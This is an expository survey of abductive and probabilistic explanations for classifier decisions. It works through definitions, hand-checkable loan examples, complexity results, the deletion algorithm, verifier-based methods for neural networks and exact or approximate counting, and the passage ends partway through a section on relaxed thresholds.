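# Probabilistic and abductive explanations of classifier decisions

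## What is being explained, and the two definitions

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as approve or decline for a loan application, or ill or healthy for a set of test results. Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to tell people why a program returned the class it did. Some methods score how much each part of the input influenced the result, and others fit a simple model that imitates the classifier on inputs close to the case. Logic-based methods, and some related sampling methods, give a short list of facts about the case that were enough to determine the class. "Your income is below the limit" is such an explanation if the lender declines everyone with that income, whatever else is true of them.

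An *abductive explanation* is a list of facts about a person such that everyone who shares them gets the same outcome from the classifier, and no fact can be removed without losing this guarantee. A *probabilistic explanation* allows exceptions, up to a rate that the user sets in advance. Probabilistic explanations can be shorter, which may make them easier to use. The main dispute in this literature is whether the shorter length justifies the exceptions.

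### Classifiers as functions

A classifier is a function f from inputs to classes. An input x = (x1, …, xn) gives a value to each of n features, and each feature has its own range of values, such as yes or no for a guarantor, or a whole number for years in the current job. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines the feature space as the set of all combinations of those values. Theorists often consider only yes/no features and two classes, because this makes counting easy.

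Most of the research concerns decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each inner node tests one feature, each branch out of the node corresponds to some of that feature's values, and each end node, or leaf, carries a class. Any input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest outputs the class that the majority of its trees predict, while boosted trees each output a number, and the sign of the sum determines the class. A neural network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, often one that replaces negative sums with zero.

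The definitions do not depend on how f works internally. Shih, Choi and Darwiche illustrated this in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) with a classifier that computes the probability of pregnancy from three tests and answers yes if it is above a cut-off such as 90 per cent. They converted the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart whose branches may rejoin. The diagram contains no probabilities but gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, so the same sets of test results explain the decisions of both.

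### The definitions

The *instance* is the input x whose classification is being explained, and S is a set of its features. The features in S are the *fixed features*, which keep their values from x. The rest are *free features*, which may take any value in their range. A *completion* is any input that agrees with x on the fixed features. The *precision* of S is the probability that the classifier gives a random completion the same class as x.

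S is an abductive explanation of f(x) if it meets two conditions:

1. f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S.
2. No proper subset of S meets condition 1.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives the definition in this form and explains that without condition 2, the set of all features would always qualify, because its only completion is the instance itself.

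S is a probabilistic explanation at threshold δ, a number between 0 and 1, if

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ,

where z comes from some chosen distribution over inputs. The threshold is the lowest precision that the user will accept. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, state the condition for an arbitrary distribution. An earlier version by Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, uses the uniform distribution over yes/no features. Every completion is then equally likely, and precision is a plain fraction: the completions that keep the class, divided by all completions. With m free yes/no features the denominator is 2^m.

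Setting δ = 1 under the uniform distribution recovers condition 1. Suppose S has N completions. If one of them falls in a different class, the precision of S is at most 1 − 1/N. So a precision of 1 means that every completion keeps the class, and the subset-minimal sets with precision 1 are the abductive explanations. This argument requires every completion to have positive probability. Under a distribution that gives some completions zero probability, a set can have precision 1 and still fail condition 1.

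At least one set qualifies at every threshold, because fixing every feature gives a precision of 1. At δ = 0 every set qualifies, including the empty one.

### A loan decision worked through

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a tree over three yes/no features that is small enough to check by hand. The paper only numbers the features, so to make the example easier to follow, let the tree decide loan applications. Feature 1 is "income suffices", feature 2 is "has debts" and feature 3 is "has a guarantor". The tree tests income first and refuses the loan if income is too low. If income suffices, it tests for debts and grants the loan if there are none. If the applicant has debts, it tests for a guarantor and grants the loan only if there is one. In logical notation, the tree computes x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3).

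The instance is (1, 1, 1), an applicant with enough income, some debts and a guarantor, whose loan the tree approves. The tree approves three of the eight possible applicants. Counting applicants gives the precision of each set of fixed features.

| Fixed features | Completions | Approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| {1} income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {2} debts | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
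| {3} guarantor | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} income, debts | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} income, guarantor | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {2, 3} debts, guarantor | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {1, 3} and the set of all three features have a precision of 1. The larger set contains {1, 3}, so it fails condition 2, and {1, 3} is the only abductive explanation of this approval. The applicant got the loan because the income was sufficient and there was a guarantor. The explanation does not include debts, although the applicant's path through the tree tests for them. Marques-Silva makes the same point with a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, where a path tests five features but two of them are enough to determine the class. A path through a tree is therefore not necessarily an abductive explanation, even though people regard trees as transparent models.

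If the threshold is lowered to 3/4, the set {1} qualifies, and nothing smaller does, since the empty set reaches only 3/8. The explanation shrinks to "the income sufficed". Of the four possible applicants with enough income, the one with debts and no guarantor would still be refused, so the shorter explanation omits the fact that the guarantor mattered.

### Precision and confidence

The probability in these definitions is taken over inputs. It differs from the confidence score that many models attach to their output, which is computed from a single input. Boosted trees, for instance, add up the numbers that the trees give for that input, then use a formula to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives an example with two trees that contribute −3 and −2. The total of −5 becomes a score of about 0.0067 for the positive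 class, so the model puts the input in the negative class with high confidence.

An example from Shih and colleagues shows how much precision can differ from the classifier's own probability. Their university admissions classifier has four features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, and a good enough grade average. It admits an applicant when the probability it computes is at least 0.50. For an applicant who has all four, that probability is 0.9971. One abductive explanation of the admission consists of work experience, first-time application and the exam pass. Its precision is 1, because an applicant with those three is admitted whatever their grades. With poor grades, however, the probability falls to 0.5642, just above the threshold. Precision can also be lower than the probability. If only the exam pass is fixed, four of the eight completions lead to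 admission, so the precision is 1/2, although the probability for the original applicant is 0.9971.

Chagas and colleagues treat the first kind of gap as a defect to repair. They measure the lowest confidence among all completions of an explanation and add features until that minimum reaches a level the user has chosen. In their experiments on boosted trees, ordinary abductive explanations often guaranteed much lower confidence than the instance itself had, and the repair made them only modestly longer. Neither number measures accuracy. If a set of features has precision 1, the model makes the same prediction for everyone who matches it, but that prediction may be wrong for all of them.

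### Smallest and subset-minimal

Condition 2 makes an abductive explanation *subset-minimal*, meaning that no proper subset of it also qualifies. A *smallest* explanation has the fewest features of all the sets that qualify. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, as Bassan and colleagues note, but a subset-minimal explanation need not be smallest. For example, another applicant for the same loan has a low income, debts and no guarantor. The low income alone forces a refusal, and so do debts without a guarantor, whatever the income. So {1} and {2, 3} are both abductive explanations, but only {1} is smallest.

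The order in which a program checks the features may alone determine which of these explanations it finds. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a procedure that starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A feature stays fixed only if freeing it would let the class change. If the procedure tries income first for the refused applicant, it frees income, because debts without a guarantor already force the refusal, and the result is {2, 3}. If it tries the guarantor first, then debts, then income, the result is {1}.

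A single pass of this kind always ends in a subset-minimal set, because the property of allowing no exceptions is *monotone*, meaning that if a set of features has it, every set containing those features has it too. The result may not be the smallest such set. The terms "subset-minimal" and "smallest" also apply to probabilistic explanations, but there a single pass may not end in a subset-minimal set, because adding a feature can lower precision, as it does from {1} to {1, 2} in the table.

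One decision can have many explanations on realistic data. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 of their votes. They found 30 abductive explanations for its correct classification of one Republican. The two shortest each contained nine of the 16 votes.

### Where the definitions came from, and their other names

The underlying object is older than explainable AI. In the theory of Boolean functions a *prime implicant* is a combination of values that forces the function's result and has no redundant part. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) accounts for both words: the combination is an implicant because it necessarily implies the classification, and prime because none of its proper subsets does. Shih and colleagues applied the idea to single decisions in 2018, keeping only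 the prime implicants that match the instance, and named them PI-explanations. (Their introduction asks for the "smallest" such set. Their formal definition requires only subset-minimality, and the applicant with all four admission features has explanations of two and of three features.)

Ignatiev and colleagues reached the same object through abduction, which starts from an observation and looks for hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the predicted class, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background theory is the classifier, written as constraints that an automated solver can handle. The approach covers any model that can be encoded this way. Marques-Silva traces the recent research to these two teams, which worked independently. Darwiche and Hirth added the name "sufficient reason" in 2020, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026)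 treats all three names as equivalent.

The probabilistic version has several sources. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed *anchors*, which are sets of feature values that make the same class highly likely. In the anchors method, this likelihood is called "precision" and is estimated by sampling, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) recounts. Shih and colleagues described an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own definition. They also pointed to an older related idea from work on Bayesian networks, the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stay the same after observing the remaining features. In 2019 Wäldchen and colleagues, with neural networks in mind, defined the δ-relevant set and studied how hard it is to find a small one.

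Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, call precision "local relevance". They reverse the problem, so that the user caps the number of features and the task is to find the set with the highest precision under that cap. They also study *global explanations*, which use one set of features for the whole classifier and are measured by their average precision over all inputs.

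| Term | Equivalents in other papers |
|---|---|
| Set for which every completion keeps the class, minimal or not | weak abductive explanation (Marques-Silva); sufficient reason (Arenas and colleagues, Bassan and colleagues) |
| Abductive explanation | PI-explanation, prime implicant explanation, AXp, minimal sufficient reason |
| Precision | local relevance (Koriche and Bounia) |
| Probabilistic explanation | δ-relevant set (Wäldchen and colleagues); δ-sufficient reason (Arenas and colleagues); weak probabilistic abductive explanation (Marques-Silva) |
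| Smallest | minimum, cardinality-minimal, cardinally minimal |
| Subset-minimal | minimal |

Some authors require a "sufficient reason" to be minimal, and others do not. A "minimal" explanation may be much longer than a "minimum" one, which is the smallest explanation.

### How hard the questions are

Checking a set by listing its completions quickly becomes impractical, because 40 free yes/no features have about 1.1 trillion completions. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size, and six of its classes matter for explanations.

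- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual meaning of "efficiently".
- **NP** contains the questions where a yes has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. "Does some completion change the class?" is one, since a single such completion proves it.
- **coNP** contains the questions where a no has a short proof of that kind. "Does every completion keep the class?" belongs here, because one counterexample refutes it.
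- **PP** contains questions about majorities: do more than half of all the candidates pass some quick test? "Is the precision of this set at least δ?" is a counting question of this type.
- **Σ2p** contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a quick test succeeds?" An example is whether some set of at most k features keeps the class under every completion.
- **NP^PP** contains the questions where a yes has a short proof, but checking the proof requires answers to PP questions. Whether some set of at most k features has precision at least δ is the standard case.

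A problem is *hard* for a class if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that finding a smallest abductive explanation is Σ2p-hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the last question in the list is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1 when the classifier is a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT operations. The NP part of the difficulty comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part from having to count completions for each one.

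These complexity results describe the worst case and depend on the kind of classifier. Marques-Silva warns against using them to judge difficulty in practice, since SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. For Boolean circuits, relaxing the threshold from 1 to 0.99 may give a shorter explanation, but the problem of deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists moves from Σ2p to NP^PP, which contains Σ2p and which theorists believe is strictly larger.

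## The case for explanations that allow no exceptions

Marques-Silva, Ignatiev, Darwiche and their colleagues want the reason given for a decision to be a provable rule. One such rule for the loan tree is that anyone with enough income and a guarantor gets the loan. One refused applicant who met both conditions would disprove it, and a program can establish that no such applicant is possible. Marques-Silva thinks this matters most in what European Union documents call high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

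A rule without exceptions also needs no assumption about who applies. The set {income} has a precision of 3/4 if all eight possible applicants are equally likely. If instead half of the real applicants with enough income have debts and no guarantor, its precision falls to 1/2. The precision of {income, guarantor} stays at 1 under any mix of applicants because the set has no exceptions. If a set allows even one exception, its precision is 0 under a distribution that puts all its weight on that exception.

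The third argument is that abductive explanations never give the same reason for opposite decisions. Marques-Silva objects that popular explanation methods can give a reason that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one, and counts the sampling-based anchors among the methods without a guarantee against this. Any two abductive explanations of opposite decisions must conflict on the value of at least one feature, because otherwise an applicant could match both, and the classifier would have to approve and refuse the same person.

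Probabilistic explanations lack this protection, as the loan tree shows at a threshold of 3/4. One applicant has debts, enough income and a guarantor, and the tree approves the loan. "The income sufficed" explains this approval. A second applicant has debts and enough income but no guarantor, and the tree refuses the loan. "Has debts" explains this refusal, since the tree refuses three of the four possible applicants with debts. But both applicants have debts and enough income, so each matches the reason given to the other.

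### The deletion algorithm

The procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues that frees features one at a time, known as deletion, is the standard way to find an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva traces it back to work by Leslie Valiant. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Start with every feature fixed at the instance's value.
2. Take one feature out of the fixed set.
3. Check whether any completion of the remaining set gets a different class.
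4. If there is none, leave the feature out for good. Otherwise put it back. Then go to the next feature, and stop when each has had one turn.

For the approved applicant with enough income, debts and a guarantor, the run looks like this.

| Feature taken out | Still fixed | Completion that the tree refuses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | debts, guarantor | low income, debts, guarantor | put back |
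| debts | income, guarantor | none | leave out |
| guarantor | income | enough income, debts, no guarantor | put back |

The result is {income, guarantor}, the only abductive explanation of this approval, so every other order of deletion ends there too.

A set of features is *sufficient* if all its completions keep the class. Sufficiency is monotone because fixing more features only removes completions. So if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is, which is enough to prove that the result is subset-minimal.

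Let E be the set that the algorithm returns. E is sufficient because the algorithm starts from a sufficient set and accepts a deletion only if the set stays sufficient. Any proper subset of E lacks some feature i in E. When the algorithm tried to delete i, the fixed set W contained all of E, and W without i was not sufficient. The proper subset is contained in W without i, so it is not sufficient either.

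By the same reasoning, a program can confirm that an explanation is minimal with few checks. A sufficient set of 20 features has more than a million proper subsets, but the program needs to test only the 20 that leave out exactly one feature.

The algorithm can also start from any smaller set that is already sufficient. Marques-Silva points out that a program can therefore correct the output of a method that offers no guarantee by using that output as the starting point for a proved explanation.

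### How a program checks a set

Step 3 is the only hard part of the algorithm. For a decision tree, the program checks each path that leads to a different class. If every such path contradicts a fixed feature, no completion can follow any of them, so the set is sufficient. The loan tree has two paths to a refusal. One requires a low income, and the other requires enough income, debts and no guarantor. Fixing income and guarantor blocks both paths. Fixing income alone leaves the second path open, and the values it requires give a counterexample. The time for one check grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

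Linear classifiers, which add up a weighted contribution from each feature, are also easy. The program keeps the fixed features at their actual values and gives each free feature the value least favourable to the predicted class. If the prediction stays the same in this worst case, it stays the same for every completion. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* applies the deletion algorithm in this way to a classifier for documents in citation networks, where the features are the words in a document and its neighbours.

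A neural network has no short paths to inspect and no separate contribution from each feature, so the program uses a verifier, a solver that analyzes the network's arithmetic. The verifier checks whether any input matches the instance on the fixed features but gets another class. It either returns such an input or proves that none exists.

Marques-Silva works through a network whose single unit computes max(x1 + x2 − 0.5, 0) for two yes/no features. The network outputs class 1 if the result is positive. The instance to explain is (1, 0). The encoding removes the maximum by writing x1 + x2 − 0.5 as t − s, where t and s are at least zero and a yes/no switch forces one of them to be zero. Then t is the unit's output, and everything else is linear. If x1 is free, the solver can set it to 0, which makes the sum −0.5 and changes the class, so x1 stays fixed. If x2 is free, the sum is 0.5 or 1.5,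 and the class doesn't change. The explanation is therefore x1 = 1.

Real networks have thousands of such units, and each one adds a switch. The verification problem is NP-hard, and plain deletion needs one query per feature, or 784 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

### The link to contrastive explanations

A *contrastive explanation* is a subset-minimal set of features such that changing their values, while keeping all others fixed, can change the class. It explains why the classifier did not reach the other outcome. For the refused applicant with low income, debts and no guarantor, the contrastive explanations are {income, debts} and {income, guarantor}, because a higher income would secure the loan if the applicant also cleared the debts or found a guarantor. The abductive explanations of this refusal are {income} and {debts, guarantor}. Each abductive explanation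 is a subset-minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Marques-Silva uses this duality to find a smallest abductive explanation by collecting counterexamples and looking for the smallest set of features that blocks them all.

### Explanations restricted to a small region

Most work on neural networks makes the queries manageable by weakening the guarantee to cover only completions near the instance. A set S is then sufficient if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S with |zi − xi| ≤ ε for all i, where ε is small. Sufficiency is still monotone, so the deletion algorithm works as before.

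The restriction weakens much of the case for certainty. The explanation no longer guarantees the same class for every input that shares the fixed features, only for those that are also close to the instance in all other respects. An input outside the region can match every fixed feature and still get a different class, so explanations of opposite decisions may again fit the same input. Someone also has to choose ε, which amounts to an assumption about which inputs matter. A larger ε admits more completions, so the smallest explanation can only stay the same size or grow. If no input in the region changes the class, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no features. The explanation still provides a proved guarantee of robustness, since no small change to the other pixels can alter the decision while the fixed pixels keep their values.

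### FAME

In *FAME* (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations), Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of queries. Ordinary deletion tests features in sequence because features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. For a loan applicant with enough income, no debts and a guarantor, freeing the debts alone is safe, and so is freeing the guarantor alone, but freeing both allows an applicant with debts and no guarantor, whom the tree refuses.

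FAME frees many pixels at once by using bounds instead of exact answers. For each rival class, it computes a linear function that is never lower than the rival's lead over the predicted class anywhere in the region. Because the function is linear, FAME can calculate how much each pixel could add to the rival's lead and sum these amounts. If the total for a group of pixels keeps every rival's lead at or below zero, the group can vary together without changing the class. FAME picks the pixels with the smallest contributions first. It then tightens the bounds by limiting how many of the remaining pixels may vary at the same time, and repeats until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the leftover pixels using the same kind of bounds.

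The result is always sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels because the bounds overestimate how much a rival class can gain. An optional last stage removes these with VeriX+, an earlier method that deletes pixels using an exact verifier.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with ε at 0.05 and 0.01. Each unit in a fully connected network takes input from the entire previous layer, while most units in a convolutional network take input from small patches. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels and the average time per explanation.

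| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

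The bounds alone were faster on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last one. The paper describes the explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected sign network they were about 19 pixels larger. Much of the speed advantage disappears if a user requires exact minimality, and on the first network the full pipeline saved almost no time. The averages come from 100 images per dataset, excluding those whose class no change within ε could alter. The team also produced explanations for a deeper network on colour photographs, which they believe are the first formal explanations for a network of that complexity.

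### Neural additive models

Another way to make proof practical is to choose a network that is easier to reason about. A *neural additive model* has one small network per feature and adds their outputs to a constant. The sign of the total determines the class. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that this structure makes it possible to find a smallest explanation, which is infeasible for ordinary networks except in toy cases.

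Suppose the total is 10, and the class changes if the total falls below zero. The worst values of four features within the region would lower the total by 2, 3, 4 and 9 respectively. These drops add up, so a set of features can vary safely if its combined drop is no more than 10. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first releases three of them, with a combined drop of 9, and leaves one fixed. If deletion instead frees the feature with the drop of 9 first, no other feature can be freed, and three remain fixed. Both sets of fixed features are subset-minimal, but only the first has the smallest possible size.

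A verifier usually cannot compute the drops exactly, so the algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound for each one and tightens them until the order of the features is certain. The queries for these bounds involve only the small one-feature networks and can run in parallel. A binary search through the sorted list then finds how many features must stay fixed, so the number of queries to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

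Bassan and colleagues compared this with ordinary deletion on three datasets, one on breast cancer and two on credit, including HELOC, which covers home-equity loans. They ran deletion once in the order the features were listed and once in an order based on the output's sensitivity to each feature.

| Dataset | Additive algorithm | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
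| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm is guaranteed to find a smaller set because it looks for the smallest one, but it isn't always faster. On HELOC, it was the slowest of the three algorithms.

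The team also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, averaging 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. When the verifier checked these explanations, only 31 per cent and 25 per cent were sufficient. This is a strong argument against relying on samples for anyone who needs a rule without exceptions. It is a weaker argument against probabilistic explanations, because a set fails the test if it has a single exception, however rare, and the test does not measure how much of the region the exceptions occupy.

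Additive models are simple because they exclude interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only when there is no guarantor. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow components that use several features at once. They prove that finding a smallest explanation then becomes Σ2p-hard again, even if each component uses at most a fixed number of features.

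They offer two ways around this. The first is a stricter test that uses each component's worst case separately, even when two components share a free feature. In their example, two components share x2. They contribute −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 = 1, so the total is always 1 and x2 can safely vary. Under the stricter test, the two worst cases of −2 add up to −4, so x2 has to stay fixed. Any set of features that passes is therefore sufficient, but it may contain more features than necessary. The second way is to build a model whose interacting features fall into small separate groups. The stricter test then gives the same result as the ordinary one, and the explanation is a smallest one in the usual sense.

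With ε at 0.1, the stricter test was the fastest method on eight of nine datasets but gave the shortest average explanations on only four. Models with small separate groups had the shortest average explanations on all nine datasets and the fastest to compute on seven. On HELOC, their explanations contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two versions of deletion, and took about 12 minutes instead of about 50. Refaeli and colleagues found that larger groups raised accuracy on a bike-rental dataset, but the algorithm had much more trouble finishing with groups of four features.

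### The objection from length

The usual complaint about abductive explanations is that they are too long for people to use, and some of their advocates agree. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls their size a drawback because human decision-makers have cognitive limits. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) adds that people may fail to relate to the explanations that formal methods compute.

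An explanation can be long for reasons other than certainty. On the breast cancer data, deletion fixed about 16 features and the additive algorithm fixed 4, although both offered the same guarantee. Most of the extra length came from the order in which features were deleted. A user who finds an abductive explanation too long could therefore look for a smaller one before accepting exceptions, at least where the model makes that search feasible.

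Advocates can also broaden each condition. An inflated explanation replaces a single value with a range that still guarantees the class, so "age is 40" might become "age is between 35 and 52". The list of conditions is no shorter, but the rule covers more people. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) proves that knowing which inputs cannot occur also helps.

These replies are convincing for tables with a few dozen columns, but much less so for images. Even the shortest explanations in the FAME experiments fixed more than 100 pixels on average, although the other pixels could change only slightly. A set that large is too long to read as a list of reasons, though a program can display it as a highlighted area.

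### The objection from confidence

As the university admissions example showed, an abductive explanation can cover cases about which the model is almost undecided. Chagas and colleagues base their objection on this and illustrate it with two iris flowers that a model classifies as *setosa*. The model gives the first flower a 0.02 probability of being another species and the second a 0.49 probability. "Petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2" is an abductive explanation for the first flower. It also covers the second, which has the same petal measurements, so a reader could easily think the model is sure about both.

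In experiments on Spambase, a dataset of e-mails with 57 features, the model's average confidence in the positive class was 0.92 for the instances it classified as positive. The abductive explanations of those decisions guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52.

Their repair is to require a minimum confidence, which takes only one change to the deletion algorithm. In step 3, an optimiser computes the minimum confidence over all completions, and the feature stays out only if that minimum meets the requirement. Fixing more features can never lower the minimum, so the requirement is monotone and the proof of subset-minimality still applies. Ordinary abductive explanations are the special case in which the required confidence is exactly at the boundary between the classes.

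Stronger guarantees usually require longer explanations, though how much longer varies a good deal. When Chagas and colleagues required every completion to keep at least 75 per cent of the instance's raw score, the guarantee for positive decisions in Spambase rose from 0.52 to 0.89, and the average explanation grew from 13 features to 19. In a mushroom dataset with 22 features, it grew from 3.3 to 8.0. For between 1 and 34 per cent of instances, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found a different explanation of the same length with a better guarantee. Allowing exceptions would not have solved the problem, because a probabilistic explanation with a precision of 0.95 can cover just as many undecided cases, along with some that the model puts in the other class.

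## The case for a probability computed from the model

Suppose a lender asks 20 yes/no questions and refuses an applicant only if exactly one answer is no. Of the 1,048,576 possible applicants, the lender refuses 20. Someone who answers yes to everything gets the loan, and the only abductive explanation of this approval contains all 20 answers. If any answer were left out, the remaining 19 would also match the refused applicant whose only no is to that question. The explanation needs every answer because of these 20 applicants, even though the empty set, with no answers fixed, already has a precision of 0.99998.

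Arenas and colleagues call abductive explanations too rigid because they depend on the worst case, however unusual it is. Like Wäldchen and colleagues, they accept exceptions but still want proof. A program with access to the model can compute the precision of a set, so "at least 98 per cent of matching inputs get this class" can be proved just as "all of them do" can. The computation is exact for some models and has a proven error bound for others.

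### One feature instead of 251

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how large the difference in length can be, even for a very simple classifier. Their linear model has 1,000 yes/no features and returns class 1 if the weighted total is at least 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. It could be a points system where a guarantor is worth 1,000 points and each minor merit is worth one. The instance has every feature, so its total is 1,999.

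An abductive explanation has to hold even if every free feature is 0. Without the first feature, the total can't exceed 999, so the explanation must include it. That gives 1,000 points, and the other 250 points have to come from fixed minor features. Every abductive explanation therefore has 251 features.

Now fix only the first feature. A random completion sets each of the other 999 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it stays in class 1 if at least 250 of them are 1. Let X be the number of ones. Its mean is 999/2 = 499.5, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often X strays far from the mean:

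Pr[ |X − 499.5| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (3 × 499.5) ).

The class changes only if X is 249 or less, which is at least 250.5 below the mean. With t = 250.5, the exponent is −62,750.25 / 1,498.5, or about −41.9, and the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The precision of the first feature alone is therefore well above 0.999999. The other 250 features rule out applicants with fewer than 250 minor merits, but the average applicant has about 500 if each merit is an independent coin toss.

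### Counting exactly, and how much it saves

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, measured the savings on real data. Some of their experiments use naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one number for each feature value and are therefore a kind of linear model. In a small example, one such classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether they like each of five stations. It predicts "young" for a listener who likes stations 1 and 5 but not 2, 3 or 4. Stations 1, 2 and 5 form an abductive explanation. If station 2 is also free, the class changes in only one of the eight completions, a listener who likes all five stations. The precision of stations 1 and 5 is therefore 7/8, which is enough at a threshold of 0.85. Freeing station 5 too would lower the precision to 9/16.

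With more features, a program can't list the completions, but it can count them with a table. It rounds each feature's contribution to a whole number, then takes the features one at a time. To count the ways the first k features can total at most r, it looks up the number of ways the first k − 1 features can total at most r − v, for each value v that feature k can contribute, and adds these counts. For four features that each contribute 1, 2 or 3, with a pass mark of 8, the table shows that 50 of the 81 inputs pass. If the second feature is fixed at 1 and the fourth at 3, then 6 of the remaining 9 pass, a precision of 2/3.

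In the experiments, Izza and colleagues started from an abductive explanation. If it had more than seven features, they removed features one at a time as long as the precision stayed at or above δ. The table gives the average number of features.

| Dataset | Abductive | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.90 | Average precision at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 10.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.924 |
| chess | 12.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.960 |
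| adult | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.979 |
| vote | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.998 |

The features saved on the mushroom and chess data are a real gain from allowing exceptions, not the result of a poor order of deletion, because Izza and colleagues started from smallest abductive explanations, which are easy to find for linear classifiers. But the gain is uneven. At δ = 0.90, 36 per cent of the chess explanations still had more than seven features. The vote explanations hardly changed, mainly because most were already short enough that the procedure left them unchanged. On another dataset, xd6, the average stayed at 4.5 features at δ = 0.95, even when the target was four.

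The counting table grows with the size of the whole numbers in it, so the method is fast only when the contributions have few digits. Izza and colleagues kept three decimal places and reported a negligible loss of accuracy. The count is exact for the rounded classifier, which may disagree with the original on inputs near the pass mark.

Exact counting is infeasible even for linear models when the weights have many digits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves this with the knapsack counting problem of finding how many subsets of n whole numbers have a sum within a given limit. The proof uses the numbers as the weights of a linear model and sets the pass mark one above the limit. Each input then corresponds to a subset, and the model puts the input in class 0 exactly when the subset's sum is within the limit. For an instance in class 1, the precision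 of the empty set is 1 minus the fraction of the 2^n subsets whose sum is within the limit. Computing this precision exactly would therefore solve the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can find even the size of a smallest probabilistic explanation of a linear model at an arbitrary δ, though the problem is easy at δ = 1. Just deciding whether the empty set qualifies may require counting all the inputs that the model puts in the same class as the one being explained.

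One option is to accept an approximate count. In later work on locally minimal explanations, Izza and colleagues use a program that estimates the number of solutions of a logical formula to within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen probability. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, it would report a true count of 1,000 as a number between 909 and 1,100. They apply it to tree ensembles and to neural networks with binary weights.

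### Letting the threshold move

Sets whose precision is almost exactly δ cause the difficulty, because a program needs a very accurate count to tell which side of the threshold they are on. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest allowing a gap just below δ where the program may give either answer. It must still accept sets with a precision of at least δ and reject those below the gap.

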